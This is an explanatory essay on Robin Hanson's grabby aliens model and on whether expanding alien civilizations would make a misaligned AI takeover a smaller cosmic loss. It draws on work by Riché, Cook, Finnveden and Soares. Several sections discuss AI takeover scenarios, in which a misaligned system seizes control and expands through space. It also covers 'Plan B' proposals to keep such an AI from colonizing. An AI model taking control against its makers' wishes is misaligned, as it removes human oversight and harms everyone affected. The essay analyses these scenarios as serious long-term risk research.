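# Would aliens fill the universe anyway? Robin Hanson's argument about the cosmic stakes of AI, and the reply from differing values

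## The grabby aliens model

An AI catastrophe could kill the people now on Earth and also prevent whatever their descendants would have done with the galaxies within reach. If expanding alien civilizations will occupy most of the universe whatever happens here, that second loss may be smaller than it looks. How much smaller depends on where those aliens are, if they exist at all, and on what they would do with the space.

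The catastrophe is a takeover by a misaligned AI, a system far more capable than people that takes control and pursues goals its makers would not endorse. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this will happen. On the podcast Bankless in April 2023, he said the scenario requires several separate assumptions. One system must find a way to improve itself that works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement, its owners must fail to notice, and its goals must drift far from theirs along the way. He thought each assumption somewhat unlikely and the combination quite unlikely. His model of aliens does not depend on any view about AI.

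### Grabby and quiet civilizations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues sort civilizations by how they affect the space around them. A grabby civilization, which Hanson also calls "loud", keeps expanding at a steady speed, visibly changes the volume it occupies, prevents others from arising there, and lasts unless another grabby civilization displaces it. A quiet civilization, as humanity has been so far, stays near its origin and leaves little mark on the universe.

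The model works even if most civilizations don't want to expand. If a thousand arise and only one expands, that one ends up with a great many galaxies while each of the others holds a planet or a few stars, so it holds nearly all occupied space. On Bankless, Hanson compared this to a new island, which fills with life even though most plants and animals never leave the place where they were born. The same reasoning applies inside a civilization, which has to keep restraining every faction that might launch a colony if it is to stay quiet. Hanson thinks humanity might manage this, since a world that settles its large questions by consensus would have good reason to forbid the first interstellar colony, whose settlers would be permanently out of its control. Even if humanity does, the model still holds as long as some other civilizations fail to.

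### Why humanity looks early

The main argument that grabby civilizations exist starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and some of its stars will shine for trillions of years more.

The puzzle rests on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Evolution had to pass through several steps to reach us, and some of them may have been "hard". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines a hard step as one that was unlikely to happen in the time available. Popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and human intelligence.

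Take one such step, and say that it needs *a* years on average, where *a* is much longer than the time *T* for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that it happens in time is then about *T*/*a*, so doubling the time doubles the chance. For two steps that must come in order, the chance is about *T*²/(2*a*₁*a*₂). For *n* steps it is

P(*T*) ≈ *T*ⁿ / (*n*! · *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ)

Nobody knows the *a*'s, but they only set the constant in front, so the chance grows as time to the power *n* whatever they are. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell has to collect several rare mutations before it turns malignant. The timing of human cancers follows a power law.

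On Bankless, Hanson compared Earth, which will have been habitable for roughly 5 billion years in all, with the average planet, which he said lasts about 5 trillion years, a thousand times as long. If advanced life takes six hard steps, a planet of that kind has 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ times Earth's chance of ever producing it. Half of that chance falls in the last 11 percent of the planet's life, so the best guess for when a civilization will appear is trillions of years from now.

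That figure comes from comparing just two planets, on the assumption that the long-lived one is as hospitable as Earth. In a fuller calculation, Hanson and colleagues varied the rate of star formation, the number of steps and the maximum time a planet can stay habitable. When they assumed six steps and excluded planets that stay habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity still fell within about the earliest 11 percent of civilizations. When they included planets that stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity fell within the earliest 1 percent on every setting they tried.

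A rival explanation is that the planets of small, long-lived stars are barren. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, notes that if the hard steps are real, we should be surprised to find ourselves orbiting a yellow star, unless life cannot arise on tidally locked planets, which keep one face permanently towards their star. If such planets are lifeless, much of the puzzle disappears. Hanson and colleagues answer that small stars would have to be ruled out almost entirely, not just made somewhat less hospitable. They add that tidal locking and stellar flares are obstacles to life that follows Earth's path, and that most of these obstacles would hardly affect life on an ocean world, for instance. This reply assumes that there are many paths to intelligence, but we have seen only one.

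We look early only compared with civilizations that could arise much later, and grabby civilizations would prevent those from arising. If grabby civilizations fill the universe within the next few billion years, the planets that would have produced civilizations a trillion years from now will already be occupied. Any civilization that sees an empty universe must therefore have arisen before it filled up, and among those civilizations, a date of 13.8 billion years is not unusual.

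### Three parameters and what they give

The model has three free parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fix each with one kind of observation.

The power *n* is estimated from Earth's history. On a planet that completes all its hard steps, each step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years long, with about 1.1 billion left, which suggests about four hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. The paper uses six as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

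Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's timescale, which sets how often grabby civilizations are born, from today's date. They treat that date as a random draw from all the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, which narrows the birth rate to within roughly a factor of two. The universe's current age of 13.8 billion years is therefore an input to the model rather than a prediction, and the model describes a history of the universe in which that is an ordinary time for a grabby civilization to begin.

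The model infers that grabby civilizations expand quickly from the fact that we see none, even though it estimates that they already hold 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe. This inference relies on another selection effect. Suppose a civilization begins a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of space. Its light reaches us after a billion years. If it spreads at half the speed of light, its frontier arrives a billion years after its light, which gives us a long time to see it coming. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, that interval shrinks to about 110 million years. The faster such civilizations expand, the fewer places there are from which their light could have reached us before they did, and if they had reached us, we would not be here. In a January 2021 post, reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson added that a grabby civilization we could see would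 almost certainly look enormous, so bigger telescopes would not help.

Expansion speeds below a third of the speed of light are hard to reconcile with an empty sky. Even half the speed of light is a little hard to reconcile, because in the paper's simulation with six steps and that speed, at least three quarters of grabby civilizations can already see another when they arise. Hanson's usual phrase, "roughly half the speed of light", is therefore best read as a lower figure. This assumes that we would recognise an altered galaxy. If the changes are subtle, we can't infer anything about speed from the empty sky, and astronomers might instead look for faint circular borders.

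With the three parameters set, grabby civilizations in the model arise about once per million galaxies, and each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants set out now, they would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years; Hanson usually says a billion. Quiet civilizations could be far more common and still be out of reach. According to Grabby Aliens, the model's website, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than ten thousand quiet ones for every grabby one.

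### Is our date a random draw?

The model counts humanity's date among the birth dates of grabby civilizations, even though humanity is not grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues defend this with a comparison. Someone stranded on an unknown planet judges from the way things fall that they could jump 1.3 metres, compared with half a metre at home, and concludes that gravity there is about as strong as on Mars. The conclusion holds even if they never jump. In the same way, they argue, the date at which we could have begun to expand is informative even if we never do.

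That seems right, but it leaves open which population we are a random draw from. In the forum post *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, Lorec points out that if the later universe is full of conscious beings, nearly everyone who ever lives will live late, inside a grabby civilization. Living before then would be at least as strange as the earliness the model was meant to explain. Our position therefore supports the model if we count civilizations by when they began, but is evidence against it if we count individual observers. Hanson could reply that the model is about when civilizations begin, and that even a vast civilization in the far future would have begun at a date not very far from ours. That reply keeps the model consistent, but it doesn't explain why an observer should ignore the odds against belonging to the founding generation. Lorec's solution is to suppose that most civilizations soon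 produce an AI that eliminates sentience and keeps the resources. The later universe would then have few observers, so being early would not be strange.

A commenter on Lorec's post objects that a person is the child of particular parents and could not have been born in another epoch, so reasoning as if one might have been is like rolling a six-sided die and calculating the odds for a twenty-sided one. This objection is harder for Hanson to dismiss than it may seem. In a large enough universe, a few civilizations will arise early with or without a deadline, and their members will all be puzzled by how early they are. Our date is evidence for a deadline only if we can assume that we are not one of these flukes. Hanson and his colleagues assume this because they see no good reason to think our place in space and time is unusual. That is a reasonable default, but the argument then relies heavily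 on one data point. How much it should change someone's mind also depends on their prior beliefs, since someone who is confident that travel between galaxies is impossible will more readily believe that we are a fluke.

### Were the hard steps hard?

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) have since published one, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had inferred hard steps because humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable life, and he saw no particular reason why an easy process would have been delayed so long. Mills and colleagues, who are mostly earth scientists and astronomers, propose several reasons, mainly a lack of oxygen. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, which Earth has reliably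 had for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9 percent of its history. On this view, humans evolved late because they could not have survived on Earth earlier, and they evolved fairly soon after they could.

They also question the evidence that the steps were improbable, which is mainly that each seems to have happened only once. A step could have happened more than once without leaving evidence, because rare lineages die out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic machinery by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody would know about them. In other cases, the first lineage to make an innovation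 may have crowded out later ones, or changed the planet so that the innovation could not arise again.

The grabby aliens model can accommodate part of this. As Hanson and colleagues had already shown, a fixed delay, such as a wait for oxygen, shortens the time available for the hard steps but leaves the power law in place for any that remain. With fewer hard steps, the power would be lower and our earliness less puzzling. If there were no hard steps, the factor of 10¹⁸ would disappear, along with most of the reason to think we are early. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They concede that the five leading candidates are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts. They also propose using telescopes to test their view, which predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets.

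Their paper is still consistent with aliens being common. If no step was hard, civilizations like ours should be common on old enough planets, and the empty sky becomes more puzzling. Either almost none of them expand or something reliably stops those that try. We would have to drop the figure of one grabby civilization per million galaxies, and with it the estimate of how long the galaxies around us would stay empty if nobody from Earth claimed them.

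## The argument that aliens make an AI disaster a smaller loss

People associate Hanson with the argument that an AI disaster would be a rather small loss for the universe. But others inferred this from his model, and his own remarks partly support the opposite view.

*Parfit + Singer + Aliens* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2022) makes the general point in a discussion of longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Suppose that alien lives have moral value and that we discover aliens nearby. Tabarrok argues that if a catastrophe then destroys humanity, another civilization will expand into the space we would have filled. If humanity survives and expands, he argues, most of its gains will come at the expense of a civilization that might have taken its place.

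The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in a 2023 comment, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Maxime Riché, 2025). He thought it reasonable to put a 90 percent chance on aliens settling the solar systems we would have settled if we went extinct, and to expect their civilizations to be about as valuable as ours. Preventing extinction would then change how someone uses those systems' resources, but not whether anyone does. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

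Tabarrok and MacAskill make their point about human extinction. Someone who applies it to AI could be making any of three claims. The first is that aliens would take our region of space if we did not. Our region is the part of space that a civilization or AI from Earth could occupy before meeting others. The second is that our region is a tiny share of a universe that will fill up anyway. The third is that an AI expanding from Earth would be just one more grabby civilization among many. These claims need different premises, and one can accept any of them without the others.

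### What Hanson has said

Hanson's most relevant remarks come from the Bankless interview, recorded shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He opposed the pause and expected it to turn into a ban lasting decades, because the underlying fear of AI would never go away, much as safety rules had stopped nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. He said a world that kept making such decisions might well become a quiet civilization, and that this was what was at stake in banning AI.

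He said of the empty space between us and the nearest grabby aliens that "you either grab it or somebody else does." He compared this with theft. In a society with laws, "someone else will steal it if I don't" is a bad excuse because people can band together to stop thieves. Powerful aliens could also band together to stop others from grabbing space, but the empty sky suggests that nobody has.

The remark supplies one premise of the argument, that space will not stay empty for long. But Hanson was using it to argue for expansion. He clearly regrets the prospect of a quiet future, which he would have little reason to do if it made no difference who took the galaxies. He was willing to accept a lot to avoid that future, including conflict, possibly war, and descendants who would seem alien to us. The economist Wim Naudé also sees aliens as a reason not to be complacent about the cosmos, though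 his advice is hardly cautious. He recommends speeding up the development of AI as a precaution, and growing rich enough to expand into the galaxy.

Hanson compared a future with AI to a future without it. The argument about an AI disaster instead requires comparing a future that people would endorse with one that a misaligned AI controls.

### If aliens would take our region anyway

The claim that aliens would replace us holds only if the disaster leaves our region open to them. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would do that, but the forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* points out that a misaligned AI probably would not, because it would take the resources for itself. In the post's example, there is one advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies. If a nanotechnology accident kills us, a neighbour can eventually move into our hundred galaxies and do something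 worthwhile with them, but it can't if an AI has turned them into paperclips.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let the value of our region be 1 if human descendants fill it, *a* if aliens fill it, *m* if a misaligned AI fills it, and 0 if it stays empty. Suppose that aliens would eventually reach a share *r* of the region if nobody from Earth did. Then

loss from plain extinction = 1 − *ra*

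loss from an expanding AI = 1 − *m*

Plain extinction here means that humanity ends and leaves behind nothing that expands. If an expanding AI produces nothing of value (*m* = 0), the losses are as follows.

| Share aliens reach (*r*) | Plain extinction, aliens as good as us (*a* = 1) | Plain extinction, aliens half as good (*a* = 0.5) | Expanding AI (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
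| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neither *r* nor *a* appears in the formula for the expanding AI. Aliens make extinction a smaller loss because they can use what we leave behind, but an expanding AI would leave them nothing. Their presence therefore makes the AI worse than extinction whenever *m* is less than *ra*. If *r* is 0.7 and aliens are half as good as us, an AI would have to achieve more than 35 percent of what our descendants would have achieved to be better than leaving the region to the aliens.

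The weak point in this reply is the assumption that the AI expands. A commenter on the same post doubts that we can be highly confident of it. An AI catastrophe might come from many systems rather than one determined superintelligence, and some versions might leave nothing capable of crossing space. Even an AI that did expand might lose its territory to stronger aliens, or trade with them. If the chance of expansion is *q*, the expected loss is

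*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *ra*)

With *q* at one half, *r* at 0.7, *a* at 1 and *m* at 0, the result is 0.65. So aliens can make an AI disaster a smaller loss, but only to the extent that the AI doesn't do what people usually fear it would do after taking over.

### How much of our region would aliens reach?

The figure of 0.7 comes from a simulation that Lukas Finnveden published in 2019, which a commenter on the forum post quotes. On average, expanders from Earth would find about 95 percent of the universe within their reach already occupied when they arrived. This calculation counts only the other 5 percent as our region. If nobody from Earth came, aliens would eventually reach about 70 percent of that region, so *r* is 0.7, and the rest would stay empty. The commenter concludes that preventing an AI takeover would be about three times as good as preventing extinction, for someone who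 values aliens as highly as humans and the AI's future no more than empty space. All of this assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it.

The 70 percent is rounded up from the 64 percent that Riché uses in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025). Using 64 percent would raise the loss from extinction to 0.36 if aliens are as good as us and 0.68 if they are half as good. The share ranges from roughly a half to four fifths, depending on the assumptions about planets and travel speeds.

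A harder problem is that the answer depends on how we reason from our own existence. Finnveden's estimate uses the self-indication assumption, which gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This favours a universe in which civilizations are common, but not so common that we should have seen them already. Tristan Cook compared several such rules in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). Under the self-indication assumption, we should be almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations we could one day meet. Under one version of the self-sampling assumption, which instead treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, we should be about 85 percent confident that there are none.

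The second result contradicts Hanson's, even though Cook thinks Hanson was implicitly using a similar rule. Much of the disagreement depends on red dwarfs, the small, long-lived stars that made humanity look early. If it is certain that their planets can support advanced life, the self-sampling rule also implies that grabby civilizations are probably within reach. If nobody else is within reach, *r* is 0 and extinction loses everything.

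Riché got his figure of 84 percent by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. It is an estimate of how much of the resources a civilization from Earth would have used would go to other civilizations if ours were absent. The estimate also relies on an assumption about how to make decisions. If the universe is large enough, exact copies of you exist elsewhere and will choose whatever you choose. Under evidential decision theory, in which the value of an act depends partly on what it reveals about such copies, you should treat your choice as if it settled theirs too. You should then give more weight to worlds with many civilizations, because they contain more copies of you, though each copy's descendants get less space in a more crowded universe.

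So the 84 percent is partly a weight for making decisions, and someone who rejects the reasoning about copies should not read it as a forecast. Riché finds that if you count only the effects you cause yourself, other civilizations would recover at most half of the resources on Cook's estimates and at most 1 percent on Finnveden's. He concludes that someone who reasons this way can probably ignore the idea.

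Hanson's model gives a higher figure for *r* than any of these, close to 1, because its grabby civilizations are near enough and fast enough to fill almost any gap we left. If aliens were as good as us, our extinction would then be almost no loss to the universe, but the loss from an expanding AI would still be 1 − *m*.

Aliens would arrive up to 40 billion years later than we would, and some stars would burn out in the meantime. Riché roughly guesses that this lowers his figure from 84 percent to about 79. He also notes that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which will stay habitable for about another billion years. That would raise the share recovered even if there were no aliens, though on Hanson's model it may not help much. Animals and complex cells would probably survive us, so most of the steps to intelligence would not need repeating. But if the step from animals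 to human intelligence was a hard one, a billion years is unlikely to be enough.

### A tiny share of a full universe

Someone could argue that even if an expanding AI ruined our region of the universe, the loss of one region would hardly matter. Hanson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that once expanding civilizations have filled the universe and met, they will have another 100 billion years or so to deal with one another. He estimates that there are millions of these civilizations. If one region were wasted, the history of the others would be much the same.

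This version assumes that aliens will fill the universe, that what they fill it with will be valuable, and that a loss counts for less when it is a smaller fraction of the whole. The last premise is the doubtful one. If the value of the universe is the sum of the value of its parts, our region is worth the same however many other regions there are. Most people think this way about disasters on Earth. An earthquake that kills ten thousand people is not a smaller tragedy today than it would have been when the world's population was a tenth as large.

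Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the loss would still be very large in absolute terms. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), he considers the case in which the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away. If both sides set out at the same time and speed, they would meet about 250 million light-years from Earth. A sphere of that radius contains tens of thousands of large galaxies and more than a thousand trillion stars, and a misaligned AI could waste all of them before it met anyone. In 2023 he put the region at stake at a sphere of about a billion light-years. In one of Cook's scenarios, a civilization from Earth ends up with about 0.1 percent of the space it could have reached in an otherwise empty universe, and that still includes at least 100,000 galaxies.

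On some views, the fraction does matter. Suppose the value of *N* well-used regions grows like the logarithm of *N*. Losing one region then lowers the total value by about 1/*N*, which is negligible when *N* is in the millions. Someone might hold such a view because they mainly want intelligence, art, or knowledge to exist somewhere, and the millionth civilization adds little to that. This is a reasonable thing to want, and aliens could provide it even if our region were lost. But the view gives less reason for indifference if each civilization would produce things that no other would. Someone who values variety could then think our region irreplaceable even in a universe with many others.

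Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by how well off its inhabitants are on average, also makes the size of the rest of the universe relevant. If a million regions are full of happy beings, whether the beings in one more region are happy or unhappy barely changes the average. The same view implies that a century of misery on Earth would barely matter either, since Earth is a far smaller share of that universe than our region is. Few people who call the loss of our region negligible would accept this about the people now alive. If the universe is infinite, every finite region has a share of zero, and no disaster in any of them would count. Adding up total welfare also has problems in an infinite universe, as Cook notes, so infinity doesn't show that totals are the right measure. It does suggest considering what our choices would change rather than how large that change is as a fraction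 of everything.

Aliens reduce the stakes in one sense. If they leave a civilization from Earth with only 5 percent of the space it could otherwise have reached, then anything our descendants or a misaligned AI do there will be on a twentieth of the scale. That weakens the case for putting the far future ahead of people alive today. But estimates of how many lives the future could hold differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so a factor of 20 makes little difference to them.

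### One more grabby civilization

A misaligned AI that spread through space would meet Hanson's definition of a grabby civilization. In the Bankless interview, a host remarked that an expanding alien civilization is another form of the AI alignment problem, since it too would rearrange matter according to values that might not be ours. When asked whether the aliens might be AIs, Hanson said they almost surely are. If artificial minds are filling the universe anyway, singling out the one that started on Earth can seem parochial.

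But the definition of "grabby" only covers what a civilization does to the space around it. A civilization of happy artists and a machine that makes paperclips can be equally grabby. The step from "one more grabby civilization" to "no great loss" therefore depends on the AI doing about as much good as a typical alien civilization, or *m* = *a* in the notation above. The loss would then be 1 − *a* with an expanding AI and 1 − *ra* with plain extinction. The AI would be the better outcome because it would leave no space empty. If *m* and *a* were both 0.5 and *r* were 0.7, the loss would be 0.5 with the AI and 0.65 with extinction.

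That result comes entirely from the assumption about *m*, which would reduce the loss just as much if there were no aliens. *m* could also equal *a* because both are low. Perhaps most civilizations lose control of their own AIs, and most of what is expanding through the universe is worthless. Another worthless expander would then be typical, but it would still have taken the place of something better, and its neighbours would be unlikely to make up for the loss.

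The comparison also leaves out conflict at the borders between civilizations. Cook considers a deliberately simple case in which all the grabby civilizations within reach of one another fight over all the space they can reach. The winner takes everything it could have reached alone, the others lose everything, and on average the fighting wastes resources. If a misaligned AI were more likely than our descendants to start such a war, or worse at making peace, the damage would spread beyond our region, and 1 − *m* would understate it.

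### Which risks would matter less

Riché considers how this argument would change the priorities of people who want to improve the long-term future. He assumes that value adds up across the universe, that the reasoning about copies is sound, and that alien civilizations would produce about as much value from the same resources as one descended from us. On those assumptions, he estimates that preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics would be at least 84 percent less important than making sure that whatever expands from Earth has good values. His comparison covers only the long-term future, and he accepts that the ordinary reasons for preventing these disasters, such as saving the lives of people now on Earth, are unaffected.

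The same assumptions shift priorities within AI work but don't make AI less important. In his introduction to the series, Riché suggests giving somewhat lower priority to safety work that mainly helps a civilization from Earth survive, and more to work that improves the values of any civilization that does expand. He also raises the possibility that some safety work could backfire. A weak misaligned AI might destroy both civilization and itself, which would leave our region to the aliens. If safety measures prevent that accident but not a later takeover by a more capable system, the aliens would not get the region. This conclusion follows only because the calculation puts no value on the people the first accident would kill.

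He also proposes "Plan B" AI safety, which would try to keep any AI that takes over from expanding into space. For example, developers might train early systems to prefer not to colonize space, and remove that preference later if the systems accept correction. In the notation above, success would change the outcome from an expanding AI to plain extinction and recover *ra* − *m*. If *r* is 0.84, aliens are as good as us and the AI is worthless, that would save 84 percent of the value of our region, but none of the people on Earth.

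Plan B matters only if alignment has failed. If an AI takes over against its makers' wishes, their training did not give it the goals they intended, so a defender of Plan B has to explain why training would still have given it a preference for staying put. It might, since staying put is a simpler goal than wanting what humans want. But an AI with any lasting project on Earth would have reasons to expand into space, both to gather more resources and to keep potential rivals at a distance.

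Riché's figures also depend heavily on his assumption that aliens are about as good as us. He defends it as a starting point, arguing that we should assume our civilization would be typical until we know how human ancestry affects what a civilization eventually does with its galaxies. If aliens produced only half as much value as we would, the loss from extinction would rise from 0.16 to 0.58, and preventing extinction would regain most of its importance. Plan B would then save only 42 percent of the value of our region, and it would save nothing if aliens produced nothing we would care about.

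## What aliens would value, compared with a misaligned AI

Riché set *a*, the value of our region if aliens controlled it relative to its value if our descendants did, at about 1. Soares thinks *a* is far lower, but that aliens would still do much more with the region than a misaligned AI would. He explains both views in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, which Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft and conversations with Soares.

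### Soares's ranking

Soares compares what would happen to our region if different minds got what they wanted. For humans and aliens, he means roughly what the species would want if it knew more and had reflected for longer, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls its coherent extrapolated volition. Soares ranks humanity's extrapolated volition first, a random alien species' second and a misaligned AI's goals last. He guesses that value falls by a large factor at each step, even if we leave out aliens who are sadists or who want only something like paperclips.

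A reader asked in the comments whose volition counts as humanity's. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky's proposal starts from all humans, weighted equally. He predicted that starting from his own brain alone would give the same answer, because he would want everyone counted and because space holds far more resources than anyone's selfish wishes could use. If he is wrong and people would hold different values even after reflection, there is no single human standard to measure aliens against. Some people might then prefer a given alien civilization to one that other humans would build.

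Bensinger also asked Soares for the odds of seven outcomes in several scenarios. In the alien scenario, a random species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and uses our region for its own goals. The table gives Soares's odds, with rounded percentages in brackets; "~0" means less than half a percent.

| Outcome | Definition | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 percent of the future's potential value | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
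| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious civilizations of merely human minds | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 40 (43%) | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) |
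| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 |

Soares calls these numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and no model lies behind them. They also don't settle *a*, because they give the chance of each outcome but not its worth. Suppose we count Strong Utopia as 1, Weak Utopia as *w*, Pretty Good as *p*, both kinds of Meh as 0, and Weak Dystopia as −*p*. Then

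*a* ≈ (1 + *w* + 40*p* − 5*p*) / 92

If a region full of fairly happy lives is half as good as the best possible future, *a* is about 0.2, and if it is a hundredth as good, about 0.02. Soares seems closer to the second figure. He suspects, without much confidence, that giving the region to aliens would lose "orders of magnitude" of value even compared with leaving it to humans who never built superintelligence.

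This makes his position less comforting than "aliens would do better than the AI" suggests. If *a* is 0.02 and aliens reach 70 percent of our region, plain extinction would lose almost 99 percent of what our descendants could have achieved, and an expanding AI would lose all of it. The difference between the two outcomes, 1.4 percent, is still enormous in absolute terms because the region is so large.

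### Evolution and AI training

Soares expects aliens to have better values than a misaligned AI mainly because a similar process shaped them and us. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but few people want as many descendants as possible. They want things that used to go along with having them, such as food, friends, status and the safety of their children. Soares describes human goals as one "shattering" of evolution's target. Alien goals would be a different shattering of the same target, so some of them might match ours.

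AI developers instead train a system to do well at tasks chosen in the hope that doing well requires intelligence. Soares expects the resulting goals to overlap much less with ours, and to be simpler and more uniform. His typical example is a region tiled with tiny molecular squiggles. He doesn't think developers could fix this by putting many AIs in a pen and rewarding them for proliferating, because AI systems are built very differently from animals and the pen would differ from our ancestors' world in many ways nobody had thought of.

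The argument gives a good reason to put *a* above *m*, but little indication of how far above. It also leaves aside the possibility that AIs pick up human values from the human writing they are trained on, which would raise *m* even though the AIs did not evolve.

Aliens could share a few of our drives without being kind. Soares attributes humans' broad concern for others to three conditions that happened to coincide. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, they were not clever enough to calculate exactly how much they would gain from each kindness, and natural selection had too little time to reduce the resulting generosity. A species that lacked one of these conditions might care only about its own kin. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weak, and that fewer would be friendly.

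This is a problem for his alien odds, which cover only species that solved alignment. He suggests that a hive mind would find alignment easier than we do, since it would not need to rush. But a hive mind may never have had to get along with outsiders. If species that keep control of their AIs tend to have little reason to develop wide concern, then *a* is lower for the aliens we would meet than for evolved species in general.

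### Would anyone be home?

Soares also thinks that aliens are more likely than AIs to be conscious, though he doubts that most aliens are. He asks us to imagine a machine that performs a random series of actions and, if a chosen outcome doesn't follow, resets time and tries another series. It could fill the universe with paperclips without thinking. So a system can have great power to steer the world without being conscious, and he suspects that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history. The same accident might have happened to other evolved species, but he thinks people who are only trying to make a machine smart are much less likely to reproduce it.

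He puts the odds at two to one or three to one against many advanced alien species being sentient, and sees a one in four chance that his whole picture is badly mistaken. For AI, he is about 90 percent confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. He still sees some value in unconscious aliens, because they could have strange cultures and long histories and be fascinating to talk to. Someone who thinks only experience matters should set *a* lower than he does.

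Schwitzgebel and Pober are more optimistic about aliens in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that if other species behaved in equally sophisticated ways but had no experience, we would be inexplicably lucky to have it, so we should assume by default that they are conscious too. They drop this assumption for machines that people designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. This supports Soares's ordering while raising *a*. Soares could reply that our luck needs no explanation, because only conscious beings can feel lucky.

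Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that their argument does not apply to AI built on some principle other than mimicry, and a future superintelligence might be built that way. What an AI is made of can't settle whether it is conscious either. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they argue that the universe probably contains conscious species made of substantially different material from us.

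Even species that start out conscious might not stay that way. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 review of ideas about advanced civilizations, describes Milan Ćirković's suggestion that consciousness helps a species handle surprises and may fade once technology has removed those surprises. But our descendants would face the same process, so it would lower the value of both the aliens' future and ours, and might leave the ratio between them unchanged.

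### Aliens who would like to kill us

Soares thinks humans have cosmopolitan values that aliens may lack, and this is his answer to the objection that his ranking simply favours humans. These values include caring that strange minds flourish in their own way. As an example, he imagines a race of ant-people who feel nothing for us. They would murder us and lay eggs in our corpses if they could, and they trade with us only because we are too well defended. Soares would still be fond of them. He thinks humans could enjoy sharing a universe with such creatures, wish them well and treat them fairly, even if the ant-people did none of this in return.

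For the same reason, Soares thinks a cosmopolitan should care who gets which galaxy. Suppose the ant-people are about to wipe out a gentle, less advanced species on a planet in their territory. Someone with cosmopolitan values would bargain for that species' survival, but the ant-people would see no reason to spare it. A galaxy run by humans would therefore tend to have more room for other kinds of minds than one run by the ant-people. If our region turned out to be three times the size of theirs, Soares would not give them stars to even the shares.

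He still thinks a region full of ant-people is probably better than an empty one, and that meeting them could make the future better overall even though we would have less space. Much of the value he sees in aliens comes from that meeting and from the fairness of each side having its share, and neither would exist if humanity had died out before they arrived. The value of *a* after an extinction should therefore be lower than the value he places on aliens as neighbours.

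### A sample of one

All of this generalizes from humans, the only evolved species we know to have developed advanced technology. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes writers who interpret that one example differently. Brian Tomasik thinks humans are unusually compassionate and that a species that replaced us might be less so. In his view, bonobos might have done better than us, but chimpanzees or killer whales could have done much worse. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their tribe to strangers and some animals, but he also lists genocide, factory farming and a degree of planned aggression that no other primate matches.

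If Tomasik is right, *a* is below 1. If humans are unusually cruel, *a* could be above 1, at least for someone who mainly wants to avoid cruelty. Uncertainty about *a* doesn't by itself favour either side. The loss from extinction falls linearly as *a* rises, so for a given *r*, a wide spread of guesses gives the same expected loss as their average. But this uncertainty should make us less sure that *a* exceeds *m*. Soares says his guess that evolved aliens would be better than paperclip-makers could easily be wrong.

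Overlap with human values is also dangerous, because a creature that cares about pain can deliberately cause it, which a machine that wants squiggles has no reason to do. Soares thinks the worst outcomes, like the best ones, would probably come from conscious aliens. He gives an alien future about a 5 percent chance of being worse than empty space, and a future shaped by a misaligned AI less than half a percent.

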